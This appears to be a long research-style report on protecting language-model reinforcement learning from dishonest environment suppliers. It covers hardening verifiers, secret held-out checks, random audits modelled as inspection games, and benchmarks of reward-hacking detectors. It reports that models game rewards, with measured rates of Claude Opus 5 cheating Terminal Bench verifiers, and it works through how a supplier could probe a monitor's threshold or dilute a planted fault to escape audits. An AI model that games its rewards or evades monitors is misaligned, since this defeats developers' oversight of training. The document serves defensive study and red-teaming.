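A developer who holds a fixed copy of a verifier can test it with any number of planted answers before training begins, without slowing the run. The same test is risky with a hosted verifier, because the supplier could recognise requests sent outside a training run and score them honestly. Mixing the planted answers into live groups, as Huang and colleagues do, prevents the supplier from recognising them by their timing.

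To find subtler faults than a preference for harmful answers, the developer could submit pairs of responses that are equally correct but differ in one respect, such as whether the agent also read files it did not need. An honest verifier should not score the worse response higher. This test works only if the developer thinks of the right difference, and it misses harm that the verifier does not specifically reward, such as Guo and colleagues' backdoor.

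### Repairing the verifier before training

A developer can assume that every verifier has holes and close as many as possible, instead of looking for tampering. Zeng and colleagues automated this for tasks that an agent performs at the command line. Their procedure first separates the verifier from the model's workspace. It runs the supplier's reference solution, records which files change, and then copies only files of that kind into a clean sandbox for scoring. The model can no longer edit the tests or replace the programs that run them.

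Next, one model, which can read the verifier's code, tries to earn the reward without doing the task. If it succeeds, a second model proposes a repair. The procedure accepts the repair only if a reviewer finds that it has not weakened the checks, every stored honest solution still passes, and a fresh model can still solve the task from the instructions alone. The attacker then starts again on the repaired version.

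Both roles went to fairly weak models, and stronger ones tested the result. On 102 tasks from the Terminal Bench collection, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in cheating at these rates:

| What the cheating model had | Original | After separation | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Hints from published exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| The verifier's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |

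The share of honest attempts that passed fell slightly, from 93.1% to 91.2%. Repeated rounds of attack and repair also worked better than collecting up to 15 successful attacks and making one repair, which left the rate at 72.5% for a model with the code.

The repair step needs its safeguards. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which 61.9% of the repair tests that a language model wrote were defective and rejected the known correct solution. A similar loop with checks repaired nine of 11 faulty programming tasks for $3.60, so cost probably isn't the obstacle.

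The procedure is less reliable against a dishonest author than against a cheating model. Zeng and colleagues count an exploit only if a model gets the reward without completing the task as written. By this definition, a verifier has no exploit if it gives higher rewards to solutions that complete the task and also do something harmful. The procedure doesn't change the instructions, so any harm the author writes into them remains. The supplier's reference solution is also among those the verifier must keep accepting. If it contains the harmful habit, the procedure will discard any repair that makes the verifier reject that habit.

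A developer can remove this last weakness by writing its own reference solutions, or by keeping the supplier's solutions out of the set until someone has read them. Even without either step, hardening makes a planted hole less useful as long as the developer keeps the repaired version private, because the supplier no longer knows exactly which rules the model is training under.

### Hiding what the monitor measures

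Secrecy has a longer history in intrusion detection. *Anagram*, by Wang, Parekh and Stolfo, presents a network traffic detector that stores every short run of bytes, typically five bytes long, found in normal messages. It scores a new message by the share of its runs that are not in the stored set. Padding an attack with normal text lowers the score, but in the paper's tests code still took up 15–20% of each disguised attack, and the detector caught them all.

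To guard against better padding, Anagram can use a secret random mask to divide each message in two, score the parts separately, and use the higher score. If 50 of a message's 1,000 runs are new, its overall score is 5%, but if the mask puts 40 of the new runs in one half, that half scores 8%. An attacker who does not know the mask cannot tell where to place the padding and has to make every possible part look normal. Wang and colleagues found that, with all their test attacks detected, random masks left the average false-alarm rate about the same but made it vary more from mask to mask.

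Some detectors check a program's system calls and also the return addresses in its memory, which record the part of the code that made each call. *On Gray-Box Program Tracking for Anomaly Detection*, by Gao, Reiter and Song, shows that an attacker can forge these addresses and proposes making them unpredictable. One method shifts a whole code library by a random distance, but all its addresses then depend on that one secret number. Shuffling the order of the functions as well gives each function its own offset. Neither method works if the attacker's code can read the program's memory, because it can then look up the addresses.

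A developer could similarly keep secret which reward statistics it checks, but this would help little when it could check them all. Suppose the monitor could compute 20 statistics, a supplier can match 16 of them, and the developer secretly checks five. All five fall among the matched ones 28% of the time. Checking all 20 would expose the four mismatches every time, though it would require a somewhat higher alarm threshold. It would also take almost no extra work, because the rewards are already on file. Keeping the choice secret only helps when each measurement takes substantial resources. Random masks also help little, because a fault spread evenly over an environment's tasks looks the same in any random half of them.

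*Held-out tasks* are a more promising secret check. The developer writes tasks that need the same skill as the supplier's, scores them with its own verifier, and never trains on them or shows them to anyone outside. A supplier can shape how the pass rate changes in its own environment, but it can raise the held-out score only by teaching the skill. Suppose an environment's pass rate rises from 30% to 60% during training, while the pass rate on 400 held-out tasks rises from 30% to 40%. The sampling error on the held-out figure is about 2.4 points, so chance does not explain the gap.

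Gains on unfamiliar tasks are usually smaller than gains on practised ones, so the developer has to learn from honest environments how large a gap is normal. It also has to know which supplier caused the gain, but an ordinary run mixes many suppliers. Separating their effects takes an extra, smaller training run for each supplier, so this check takes the most compute of any in this group. Accidental errors can also produce a gap, as they did in Zhang's experiments with programming tests. A backdoor won't change the held-out scores if its trigger never appears in those tasks.

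Gao and colleagues' two warnings also apply here. If the developer uses different held-out tasks for each supplier, a leak to one does not help the others. The developer should also keep the tasks and the monitor's settings on machines that never run the supplier's software, since an environment that can read them may be able to adjust to them.

### What each decision gives away

Pastrana, Orfila and colleagues (2014), in *Randomized Anagram revisited*, showed that an attacker who could send Anagram messages of his choosing for a short time could work out the secret mask. An attacker who knew the mask could then evade the detector more easily than if the detector had used no mask. One possible reason is that the detector never tests a run of bytes that crosses the border between the two parts, so an attacker who knows the borders can hide something there. Pastrana and colleagues also propose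 a simple countermeasure to the attack.

A supplier can learn about a reward monitor from which environments the developer accepts. If it knows only that the alarm threshold lies somewhere between a pass rate of 0.40 and 0.72, each accept-or-reject decision can halve the range, so five well-chosen deliveries locate the threshold to within 0.01. If the developer secretly picks five of 20 statistics to check and never changes them, there are 15,504 possible choices. Identifying the right one takes at least 14 deliveries in the worst case, and a supplier can do it in 19 by pushing one statistic out of range at a time.

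Randomness in training makes each test result less reliable, and with every test the supplier uses up an environment and risks a rejection on its record. A reward monitor is therefore much harder to probe than a network detector, which can classify thousands of messages an hour. However, a supplier with several company names can reduce the risk by testing the monitor's limits under one name and selling under another.

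The developer can slow the leak in several ways:

- If it draws new statistics or a new threshold for each check, earlier answers say little about the next one.
- If it accepts or rejects 50 environments together, the supplier gets one yes-or-no answer instead of 50.
- If it delays decisions, the supplier has fewer chances to learn before the model or the baseline changes.

A supplier can also learn about the checks from contract renewals, price negotiations and bug reports, and the developer cannot cut off all of these. Honest suppliers need to know what is wrong with an environment to fix it. A reasonable compromise is to send back a few wrong verdicts that a person has confirmed, without saying which check found them or how many attempts the developer re-scored.

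Secrecy matters less for a reference verifier than for a threshold. A supplier who discovers the threshold can keep its figures just below it, but one who learns that the developer re-scores attempts still has to make its rewards agree with the reference verifier's. However, if the supplier learns which reference verifier the developer uses and can obtain a copy, it could search for wrong answers that both its own verifier and the reference verifier accept. A developer who relies on a public checker should therefore at least keep secret which checker it is and how it is configured.

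## Random audits and what they cost a dishonest supplier

A developer can use statistical monitoring to check every environment briefly, and can also pick a few at random to inspect closely with the reference verifiers, planted answers and human reading already described. A supplier who spreads a fault across more environments raises the chance that one of these audits will include a poisoned one.

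### Whether spreading exposes the supplier

Suppose the developer audits each environment with probability q, and an audit of a poisoned one reveals the fault with probability d. If the supplier has poisoned m environments, the chance of at least one find is

1 − (1 − qd)^m

With q at 0.05 and d at 0.5, the chance of finding at least one poisoned environment is 2.5% if the supplier submits one, 22% if it submits ten and 92% if it submits 100. One find may be enough, since the developer can then inspect everything else from that supplier.

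But if diluting the fault cuts d to 0.005, the chance of catching a supplier with 100 poisoned environments is again only 2.5%. When qd is small, this chance depends almost entirely on the product of m, q and d, so spreading the fault across more environments raises it only if d falls by a smaller factor than m rises.

How fast d falls depends on the auditor's tools. Suppose each audit re-scores 100 attempts, and the supplier either reverses 40% of the rewards in one environment or spreads the same number of reversals over more. If honest verifiers never disagree with the auditor's reference verifier, one reversed reward is enough for a find. If they disagree on 3% of attempts, the auditor might flag an environment at eight disagreements, which about 1% of honest environments would reach. With q at 0.05, the chances are:

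| Poisoned environments | Rewards reversed in each | Chance of a find, no honest disagreement | Chance of a find, 3% honest disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 4% | 40% | 17% |
| 100 | 0.4% | 81% | 10% |

Without honest disagreement, spreading the fault further only brings the chance closer to 86%. If there is honest disagreement, even the 10% overstates the supplier's risk, because 100 honest environments would produce at least one flag 5% of the time. Random audits therefore work well against low-and-slow poisoning only if they detect weak poison about as reliably as strong poison.

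### How large the penalty has to be

Game theorists study the decision to cheat as an *inspection game*. In the version that Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, describe, a citizen chooses whether to commit a crime and an inspector chooses whether to check. The crime brings a gain G, and getting caught costs a penalty L. Their inspector always recognises a crime, whereas *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) adds a separate chance that an inspection catches the offender, which is d here. Cheating in one environment then has a negative expected payoff if

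qdL > G

With q at 0.05 and d at 0.5, the penalty must exceed 40 times the gain. If a supplier has several poisoned environments, the chance that audits find at least one of them replaces qd. The penalty must then exceed about 4.5 times the total gain for ten environments and about 1.1 times for 100. For comparison, *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) mentions that China's export control authority fines unlicensed exporters five to ten times their illicit turnover.

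More frequent audits cannot always make up for weak ones. In a model from *On some models of many agent systems with competition and cooperation* (2012), an offender who is caught pays a fine and the game ends. Cheating pays even when the inspector checks every time if the gain exceeds

d / (1 − d) × (fine + honest income)

When d is 0.5, the gain would have to exceed the sum of the fine and the honest income. When d is 0.005, it only has to exceed about half a percent of that sum. Auditing everything may therefore do little to deter a supplier who can dilute the fault this much.

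A moderate audit rate may also deter nobody. Das and colleagues study people who can claim a larger payment than they deserve. In one of their examples, half the applicants deserve a payment of 1 and half deserve 2. An audit always exposes a false claim to 2, and the penalty is 4. Everyone tells the truth if the auditor checks slightly more than a quarter of the claims to 2, but everyone claims 2 if the rate is slightly below a quarter. In a related version with a fixed budget, everyone claiming 2 is an equilibrium under any audit policy if the budget covers checks on no more than a quarter of all applicants. Real suppliers differ in what they would gain, so deterrence would probably weaken more gradually as the rate fell, but the example shows the risk of choosing an audit rate only because it fits the budget.

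### Committing to audits that nobody can predict

In the basic inspection game, a well-known paradox is that a larger penalty does not reduce cheating. If neither side can commit to a plan, both end up choosing at random. The developer audits with probability G/L, the supplier's gain from cheating divided by the penalty if caught. The supplier cheats with probability equal to the cost of an audit divided by the value of a catch. If an audit costs $5,000 and catching a poisoned environment is worth $500,000, the supplier cheats 1% of the time. Doubling the penalty leaves that rate unchanged and leads the developer to audit half as often.

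Ishikawa and Fontanari found that penalties regain some of their effect in simulated populations of limited size, where people copy whoever is doing better. Both heavy penalties and light ones that barely exceeded the gain from crime suppressed it. Crime was most likely at penalties in between. When inspectors were extremely rare, the size of the penalty no longer mattered. These results are weak guidance for setting a supplier's penalty, because a few suppliers negotiating contracts have little in common with a population of imitators.

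A more dependable solution is for the developer to commit to an audit rate in advance and keep to it even when years of audits find nothing. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) analyses this kind of commitment, using the example of a hospital checking whether its staff misuse patient records. The auditor announces the probability of checking each target and the size of the punishment, and the offender then chooses the best target. Blocki and colleagues note that the auditor does better this way than in any equilibrium without commitment. The auditor can make the policy public because it does not reveal which targets will be drawn. The model allows one inspection at a time, and *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) extends it to several.

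A fixed number of audits per year is also a problem because a supplier who can count them will know when none remain. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) examines an inspector who must spread a limited number of visits over a longer series of periods. If the inspector can commit to the right random strategy, the inspected party behaves legally as long as inspections remain.

Suppose a developer has one audit for two deliveries and the supplier can poison at most one of them, gaining 1 if it succeeds and losing 1 if the audit catches it. If the developer always audits the first delivery, the supplier poisons the second and gains 1. Auditing the first with probability one third, and otherwise saving the audit for the second, limits the supplier's expected gain to one third. Choosing by a fair coin would be worse, because half the time the supplier would see that the audit was used up and could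 safely poison the second delivery. If the budget allows, a separate random draw for every delivery avoids this problem, because the supplier can't predict the next audit from past ones.

### Weighting audits by suspicion

It seems wasteful to audit at random when the monitor has already ranked environments by how unusual they look. Press (2009), in *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors*, worked out how far an inspector should follow such a ranking. One culprit is hidden among N people, person j is the culprit with probability pⱼ, and each inspection picks person j with probability qⱼ, regardless of who has already been inspected. The average number of inspections needed to find the culprit is the sum of pⱼ/qⱼ. If the inspector picks people in proportion to suspicion, every term equals 1 and the sum is N, exactly the same as for uniform random picks.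 Too many inspections go to the same suspicious but innocent people. The best choice is to make qⱼ proportional to the square root of pⱼ, which gives

(√p₁ + √p₂ + … + √p_N)²

For example, suppose one of 100 environments is poisoned and has a 50% chance of being among ten suspicious ones. Uniform and proportional sampling both need 100 audits on average to find it. The square-root rule audits each suspicious environment three times as often as each other environment and needs 80 on average.

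A developer who keeps a list of past audits can do much better by checking the ten suspicious environments first and then the rest, which takes about 30 audits. This advantage shrinks if audits often miss the fault, because the developer then has to recheck environments. In Press's extension to fallible inspections, the best sampling rate is proportional to √(pⱼ/sⱼ), where sⱼ is the chance that a single audit of environment j would detect its fault. For the same pⱼ, the developer therefore samples an environment more often if its faults are harder to detect.

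These calculations assume that the suspicion is accurate and that the culprit does nothing to avoid it, but a mimic can lower its own audit rate by looking normal. If a developer with 400 environments and 20 audits always inspects the 20 most unusual environments, a supplier who keeps its figures near the baseline is never audited. If the developer instead picks ten at random and uses the other ten on the most unusual, each of the mimic's environments has a 2.5% chance of being audited. With d at 0.5 and 100 poisoned environments, the developer then has a 72% chance of finding at least one, compared with 92% if all 20 audits are random. However, splitting the audits makes the developer more likely to catch suppliers who don't mimic.

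Hospitals have a similar problem on a larger scale. Yan, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Get Your Workload in Order*, report that staff at Vanderbilt University Medical Center open electronic records about 1.8 million times on a workday, which sets off more than 30,000 alerts. They argue that ranking the alerts by potential harm is inadequate because offenders can choose violations that rank low. Their policy randomizes the order of alert categories and caps the resources for each category. On the hospital's logs and a set of credit applications, it significantly outperformed policies that ignored how offenders would respond. *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (2019) makes the same criticism of the fixed priorities built into the intrusion detector Suricata. A cap would also help a reward monitor, because a supplier could otherwise use up the auditors' time with harmless but odd environments.

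Suspicion is a better guide when it rests on signs the supplier cannot easily influence, such as disagreement with a secret reference verifier or whether the supplier hosts its own verifier. The developer can also audit environments more often when the supplier would gain more by cheating. Das and colleagues do this by setting audit rates that make the possible false claims about equally unprofitable. With a penalty of 40 and a d of 0.5, an environment where a fault would gain the supplier slightly less than 1 needs an audit rate of 5%, and one where it would gain three times as much needs 15%. Mimicry cannot reduce these rates, because they do not depend on the learning curve.

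### Learning from a limited number of verified rewards

Audits can also protect a learner without deterring anyone. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2021) studies a multi-armed bandit whose learner can pay to see the true reward of any choice it makes. The attacker sees every choice and reward and can alter any reward the learner does not verify. Without verification, the attacker can ruin any efficient learner by altering a number of rewards that grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, T.

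One of their defences starts with an exploration phase in which the learner verifies every reward. Once it is confident enough about which arm is best, with a chance of error of 1/T, it chooses that arm for the rest of the run and ignores all further rewards. Tampering with the later rewards then has no effect. The expected number of verified rewards is at most proportional to

Σ log T / Δᵢ²

where Δᵢ is the gap between the average rewards of the best arm and arm i, and the sum covers every arm except the best. For a gap of 0.1, log T/Δ² is about 920 for 10,000 rounds and 1,380 for a million, so a run 100 times as long needs only 1.5 times as many checks. Halving the gap quadruples the number. Rangi and colleagues also prove that no learner can keep near-optimal performance against every attack if its number of checks grows more slowly than log T.

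If the learner has a fixed budget of B checks and the attacker has no limit, the guarantee fails. For any learner, some rewards cause a loss of at least a constant times T√(K/B), where K is the number of arms. The two results are compatible because the gaps may be too small to detect with B checks. Limiting the attacker's total tampering helps, especially if the attacker must choose the alterations before seeing what the learner does. The learner's extra loss then grows no faster than about T/√B, however large the limit is.

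The proofs assume a few arms with fixed average rewards and a check that always returns the true reward. A language model has far too many possible answers to verify each one, and reference verifiers make mistakes. Rangi and colleagues leave the extension to full reinforcement learning for future work. Their learner is safe largely because it stops learning from unverified rewards, whereas a model in training keeps updating on them. A developer who copied this defence exactly would train only on verified rewards and would not need the supplier's verifier. The result may apply better to a choice among a few suppliers, where a developer could compare verified samples of their work before committing to one.

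### Attackers whom the penalty does not reach

A penalty works best against a company that has a lot of business to lose. Losing several large contracts at once could outweigh many possible gains from cheating. But the penalty cannot exceed what the company has to lose, and a newly formed reseller may have very little. A developer could require a deposit or hold back part of the payment until it finishes its audits.

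If a rogue employee plants the fault, the company bears most of the commercial loss. The employee risks dismissal or prosecution, but only if investigators trace the fault to that person. If they manage this for one in four of the faults that audits find, the employee's expected penalty is a quarter of what it would be if they always did. A state-backed intruder may lose only access to the supplier's systems. Penalties on the company can still help indirectly in both cases by giving it a reason to review code, limit access and improve security.

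An audit after training can deter a company as effectively as an earlier one, since the company loses the contract either way. But an audit can stop an intruder who does not fear punishment only if it finds the fault before the fault changes the model, so the developer should audit before training where possible.

Finding a fault doesn't show who planted it, or whether anyone did. If 22% of honest environments had exploitable verifiers, as in Zeng and colleagues' benchmark tasks, and audits reliably found the holes, 20 audits of honest environments would find at least one 99% of the time. A developer who punished every hole would mostly punish honest suppliers, who might then raise their prices or leave the market. This is a version of the punishment cost in Blocki and colleagues' model. Requiring evidence of intent avoids this problem but weakens deterrence. If auditors can show intent for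 only one in five of the faults they find, and they rarely find faults, the penalty has to be about five times as large to deter equally well.

Harsh penalties can also discourage an honest supplier from reporting that someone has broken into its systems. Suppose an intruder has poisoned ten of its environments and the audits have a 22% chance of finding one. If the penalty is L, the supplier's expected loss from staying silent is 0.22L, so it does better to say nothing if reporting the breach would bring the full penalty. To make reporting worthwhile, the developer has to keep the total cost of a prompt report, including any business the supplier would lose, below 0.22L.

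## How reward detectors perform in tests

The audit calculations assumed a chance, such as 50%, that an inspection reveals a fault. Researchers have begun to measure how well detection works in language-model training, mostly by looking for *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task. A model can exploit accidental and planted faults in a verifier in the same way, so these tests are the closest available evidence on detecting planted faults.

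### Finding when exploitation begins

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built CHERRL, a training setup in which the experimenters know exactly what is wrong with the reward. One language model judges each answer against a written rubric, and another checks it for a single planted feature that earns a bonus:

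reward = clean score + 0.5·b

Here b is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not. The four features were particular words, a warm closing phrase, praise of the answer itself, and a fixed layout. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, eight times, once for each feature on each type of question (instruction-following and health).

The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs. In those six, the reward kept rising while the clean score levelled off or fell. A reward monitor would have recorded a rising learning curve, much like that of a useful environment. In the other two runs, the model never learned to exploit the bonus, probably because it rarely produced the rewarded feature by chance.

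The researchers dated the start of exploitation to the first step at which the average bonus and the share of top-scoring answers that had the feature both passed set thresholds. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common result. They gave several detectors the logs of the six runs, including prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the clean scores or bonuses. The most accurate detector was an agent that could read any training step and run its own statistics. A simpler monitor read the model's reasoning and answers at 16 evenly spaced steps, three examples at a time, without the scores.

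| Planted feature | Exploitation began at step | Agent's estimate | Simple monitor's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing phrase, health | 68 | 75 | No alarm |
| Words, health | 91 | 86 | No alarm |
| Words, instructions | 116 | 132 | 169 |
| Layout, instructions | 301 | 383 | 283 |
| Self-praise, health | 460 | 454 | No alarm |
| Self-praise, instructions | 478 | 482 | 332 |

The agent detected all six cases, and its estimates of when exploitation began were off by an average of 20 steps. Most of the error came from the layout run, where exploitation grew so gradually that the estimated start ranged from step 301 to 443, depending on the threshold. The simple monitor missed three cases. When the researchers also gave it the scores, it missed the same three, and its estimates for the others were less accurate overall. But it received scores for only a few sampled answers, not the whole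 curve, so this result is weak evidence of how a reward monitor would perform.

Because all six runs contained hacking, the test cannot measure a false-alarm rate. The closest thing to false alarms were two flags raised long before exploitation began. The simple monitor flagged one of the two self-praise runs 146 steps early, and a general coding agent using a Claude Haiku model flagged the other 302 steps early because the answers were getting longer. Wang, Hao and colleagues also had two runs without exploitation and some training runs without a planted bias, but they report no detector results for these.

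The agent also achieved its accuracy with complete logs, which let it compare early answers with late ones. A live monitor cannot do this when exploitation is just starting. When the researchers allowed the agent only a few tool calls, it often placed the start of exploitation near the end of the run.

A developer with an independent judge could look for the bonus more directly. The thresholds for the average bonus, 0.08 to 0.12, correspond to the planted feature appearing in 16–24% of answers. CHERRL can measure the bonus exactly because both rewards contain the same clean score. With two separate judges, disagreement unrelated to the bonus would make the measurement less precise, as it does for a reference verifier. Even the clean judge differed from human scores by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1.

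### Spotting hacks in coding transcripts

*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested detectors without training a model. Its benchmark, TRACE, has 517 transcripts of an assistant working on software tasks, 268 of which contain a reward hack. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the transcripts using a list of 54 types of hack, and three software engineers checked them. Six leading models from January 2026 looked for the hacks in one transcript at a time or in mixed groups of five or ten. The best model, GPT-5.2, scored 45% on single transcripts and 63% when it could compare them.

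These scores are not hit rates, although Deshpande and colleagues describe the 63% as the share of hacks detected. They are *macro F1* scores, which combine two kinds of error. For each class, hacked and honest, F1 is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of transcripts given that label that deserve it, and R is the share of transcripts in the class that get the label. Macro F1 normally averages the two classes. On that reading, a detector could score 45% on the full benchmark by catching 12% of hacks with no false alarms, or by catching every hack and also flagging 89% of honest transcripts. Tossing a coin would score about 50%, though a cautious detector with a lower score could be far more useful than a coin.

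The only direct measure of false alarms comes from repeated checks, which unanimously flagged 3.5% of the honest transcripts. A single check must raise false alarms at least that often on average. At 3.5%, a training run with 256 honest attempts per step would produce about nine false alarms per step, too many for a developer to investigate by hand.

Comparing attempts helped every model, but less when hacks were common. The models identified the type of hack more accurately when 90% of the attempts in a group were honest than when 25% were. During training, a successful hack can spread until most attempts at a task use it, leaving few honest ones for comparison. A developer could add attempts to the group from earlier in the run or from a model trained without that supplier's environments.

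The models were also much better at recognising mechanical tricks, such as altered tests, than misuse of tools or leaked information. They could identify such misuse only by understanding the purpose of the task. They often excused a hack if the user in the transcript had accepted the result. This last weakness matters more if the supplier is dishonest, because the supplier writes the instructions and any simulated user.

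### Forecasting exploitation from smaller runs

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, built a simulator to help developers estimate how quickly a hack would spread before they pay for a full training run. They put one of two loopholes into programming tasks. One let the model supply its own test program, and the other let it pass by satisfying only the examples in the prompt. For each task, the simulator tracks the probabilities of a correct solution, a hack and any other result. It learns from real training runs how these probabilities change, both for the same task and for others, when one result is rewarded.

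In the main test, the researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model. They then predicted when hacks would reach half of all attempts by a 4-billion-parameter model in eight training setups that differed in task order, learning rate or number of attempts. They ran each setup ten times with different random seeds. The predicted median step was off by an average of 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for an estimate from five real runs of the same setup. The predictions also ranked the setups well, with a correlation of 0.85. One setup had zero error with both methods, probably because none of its runs reached the 50% level. Without it, the average errors would be 12.9% and 26.9%.

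SimHack makes forecasts and does not raise alarms, so it has no hit rate or false-alarm rate. It also needs reference runs with labelled hacks, and labelling them requires knowing the loophole. It is therefore more useful for deciding how urgently to fix a known loophole than for finding a planted one.

The results also suggest that a supplier could learn something about a customer's large model from small experiments. But the transfer was shown only between two models of the same family on the same tasks, and the simulator needed the larger model's initial behaviour and the details of its training. Changing the order of tasks alone delayed the halfway mark by an average of 97%, when four orders that the researchers designed and selected with the simulator's help were compared with four ordinary ones. A developer can therefore make a supplier's forecast less reliable by keeping its task order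 private.

### Why these are not rates against a mimic

Nobody chose the faults in these tests to evade the detectors. Wang, Hao and colleagues picked biases typical of language-model judges, and Deng and colleagues used open loopholes. Deshpande and colleagues asked for subtle hacks, but not ones that would get past a particular detector.

A detector's hit rate on a benchmark is an average over the faults in it, but a mimic needs only one type of fault that the detector misses. Suppose a benchmark contains ten equally common types of fault, and a detector always catches nine of them and never the tenth. Its hit rate is 90% on the benchmark but zero against a supplier who knows this and uses only the tenth type. Even a crude adaptation can raise the miss rate, as it did in the tests of *Bait*, the defence that plants known answers.

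A mimic can also choose how strong to make a fault. Wang, Hao and colleagues varied the bonus for particular words in health answers. Exploitation began later with weaker bonuses, at step 70 with a bonus of 1, step 91 with 0.5 and step 133 with 0.3. It then spread almost as fast with the weaker bonuses, taking 18 to 29 steps to go from 20% to 60% of answers. The researchers tested their detectors only on runs with a bonus of 0.5, so how detection changes with strength is unknown.

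The tests also leave out faults that involve no hack, such as Guo and colleagues' backdoor, which a detector built to flag undeserved scores could not find.

### Measuring what gets past a detector

Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting The Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, offer a way to carry out the evasion analyses that Wagner and Soto called for. They assume an attacker who knows the detector and always stays just below its threshold. Every detector has a hit rate of zero against this attacker, so the hit rate cannot separate good detectors from bad ones. They instead compare the most damage an undetected attacker can do with the average time between false alarms. A cumulative-sum detector clearly beat single-reading tests on this measure in their water-tank experiments.

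A developer could evaluate a reward monitor in the same way, starting by choosing an acceptable rate of false alarms, perhaps one a month across all honest environments, and setting the threshold to match. *HACKTRACE* (2026), which presents a detector for code generation, similarly reports the share of hacks caught at false-alarm rates of 0.1%, 1% and 5%. It sets the threshold on half of the test problems and applies it to the other half.

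A *red team*, a group that plays the attacker, would then receive a full description of the monitor. Its goal would be to teach a model a harmless marker behaviour, such as ending answers with an unusual but innocent phrase, without setting off an alarm. The training would take place in a sandbox on a model that nobody will deploy. The influence of a set of tampered environments e is

I(e) = m(e) − m₀

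where m(e) is the share of answers to new tasks that contain the marker after training on e, and m₀ is the share after clean training. The result to report is the largest influence the red team achieves with environments that set off alarms no more often than honest ones do.

Suppose detector A catches 95% of the faults in a benchmark, but the red team can still raise the marker from 1% of answers to 41%. Detector B catches only 80% of the faults but keeps the marker to 9% of answers. If both have the same false-alarm rate, B protects better against a mimic.

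The red team's best result is only a lower limit on what an attacker could do, so the developer should also report how many training runs and how much time the team had. The choice of marker also affects the result. In CHERRL, the same bonus led to exploitation at step 68 for one feature, at step 478 for another, and not at all in two runs. Exploitation tended to start sooner for features that often accompanied good answers early in training. The red team should therefore try several markers, including some that the model rarely produces at first, because a single easy marker could be a poor proxy for real harm.

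### Controls for such a test

Measuring a low false-alarm rate takes many clean runs. If n independent clean runs produce no alarm, the developer can be 95% confident only that the false-alarm rate per run is below

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is 78% for two runs, 26% for ten and 1% for 299. If each run used the average GPU-hours of Deng and colleagues' runs, 299 would take about 14,700 GPU-hours with the 4-billion-parameter model and 4,000 with the smaller one. Each run can include many environments, which provide more curves to check, but the curves are not independent because the same model produces them all.

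The red team's tampered runs also need to be repeated with different seeds. If the team tries 20 designs once each, the best result will probably be partly due to luck, so the team should rerun that design with new seeds before reporting its influence. Even five reruns without an alarm are weak evidence of stealth, because the true chance of an alarm could still be as high as 45%.

The test should include honest environments from several suppliers, because the monitor's baseline and pooled tests depend on them. The red team should also build some honest environments. Otherwise, a detector might succeed by recognising the team's coding habits, and the test would overstate its ability to find tampering.

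Finally, the developer should run a *held-out detector*, which the red team has never seen, on the same runs. If it catches most of what the known detector missed, keeping one detector secret adds real protection. Detectors also need testing on unfamiliar kinds of hack. In experiments with *HACKTRACE*, some detectors trained to recognise successful shortcuts could tell them from honest passes, but could not tell failed attempts to cheat from honest failures. *RH-Detect* (2026) compares six language models as detectors and examines whether they still perform well on hacks from different sources.

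### Whether simple anomaly detection is worth keeping

In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) call classical anomaly detection methods, which count how often a system enters each state or enforce fixed rules, "inherently insufficient" for modern language models. They argue that hacking has moved from obvious surface patterns to strategies inside the model, so detectors must analyse the model's internal activity and the meaning of its output. They also warn that a model may learn to satisfy any measure that influences its training.

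The experiments support the claim that simple methods are "insufficient", if that means they cannot do the job alone. CHERRL's rewards rose while quality stalled, and the reward curves in Guo and colleagues' poisoned runs stayed close to normal. But the survey does not test a monitor that compares reward curves between suppliers, and a method that is inadequate alone can still be a useful first layer of defence. The survey's overview of detectors includes several that need little computation, such as tracking how far the model's word choices have moved from those of a reference model. The warning about training also applies less to a reward monitor whose alarms go only to people, because the model gets no reward for avoiding them, though the supplier still has a motive to do so.

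A monitor is most useful as a first layer against crude faults. Suppose 10 of 10,000 environments contain such a fault, and the monitor flags half of those and 1% of the sound ones. It produces about 105 alarms, five of them real. Inspecting 105 environments at random would find 0.1 faulty ones on average, so inspecting the flagged ones finds about 50 times as many. Against a mimic, however, inspecting only flagged environments can be worse than choosing at random.

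A reward monitor is worth keeping if the developer also audits at random and does not treat the absence of an alarm as proof that nothing is wrong. Its main drawback is the time people spend on the 100 or so false alarms. The survey argues that detectors need continuous testing against models trained to invent new hacks, because a fixed collection of known hacks encourages developers to prepare only for those. To measure how much the simple monitor helps against a mimic, the developer could run a red-team test with all its defences and again without the monitor. If the largest undetected influence hardly changed, the only reason to keep the monitor would be to catch crude faults and accidents.
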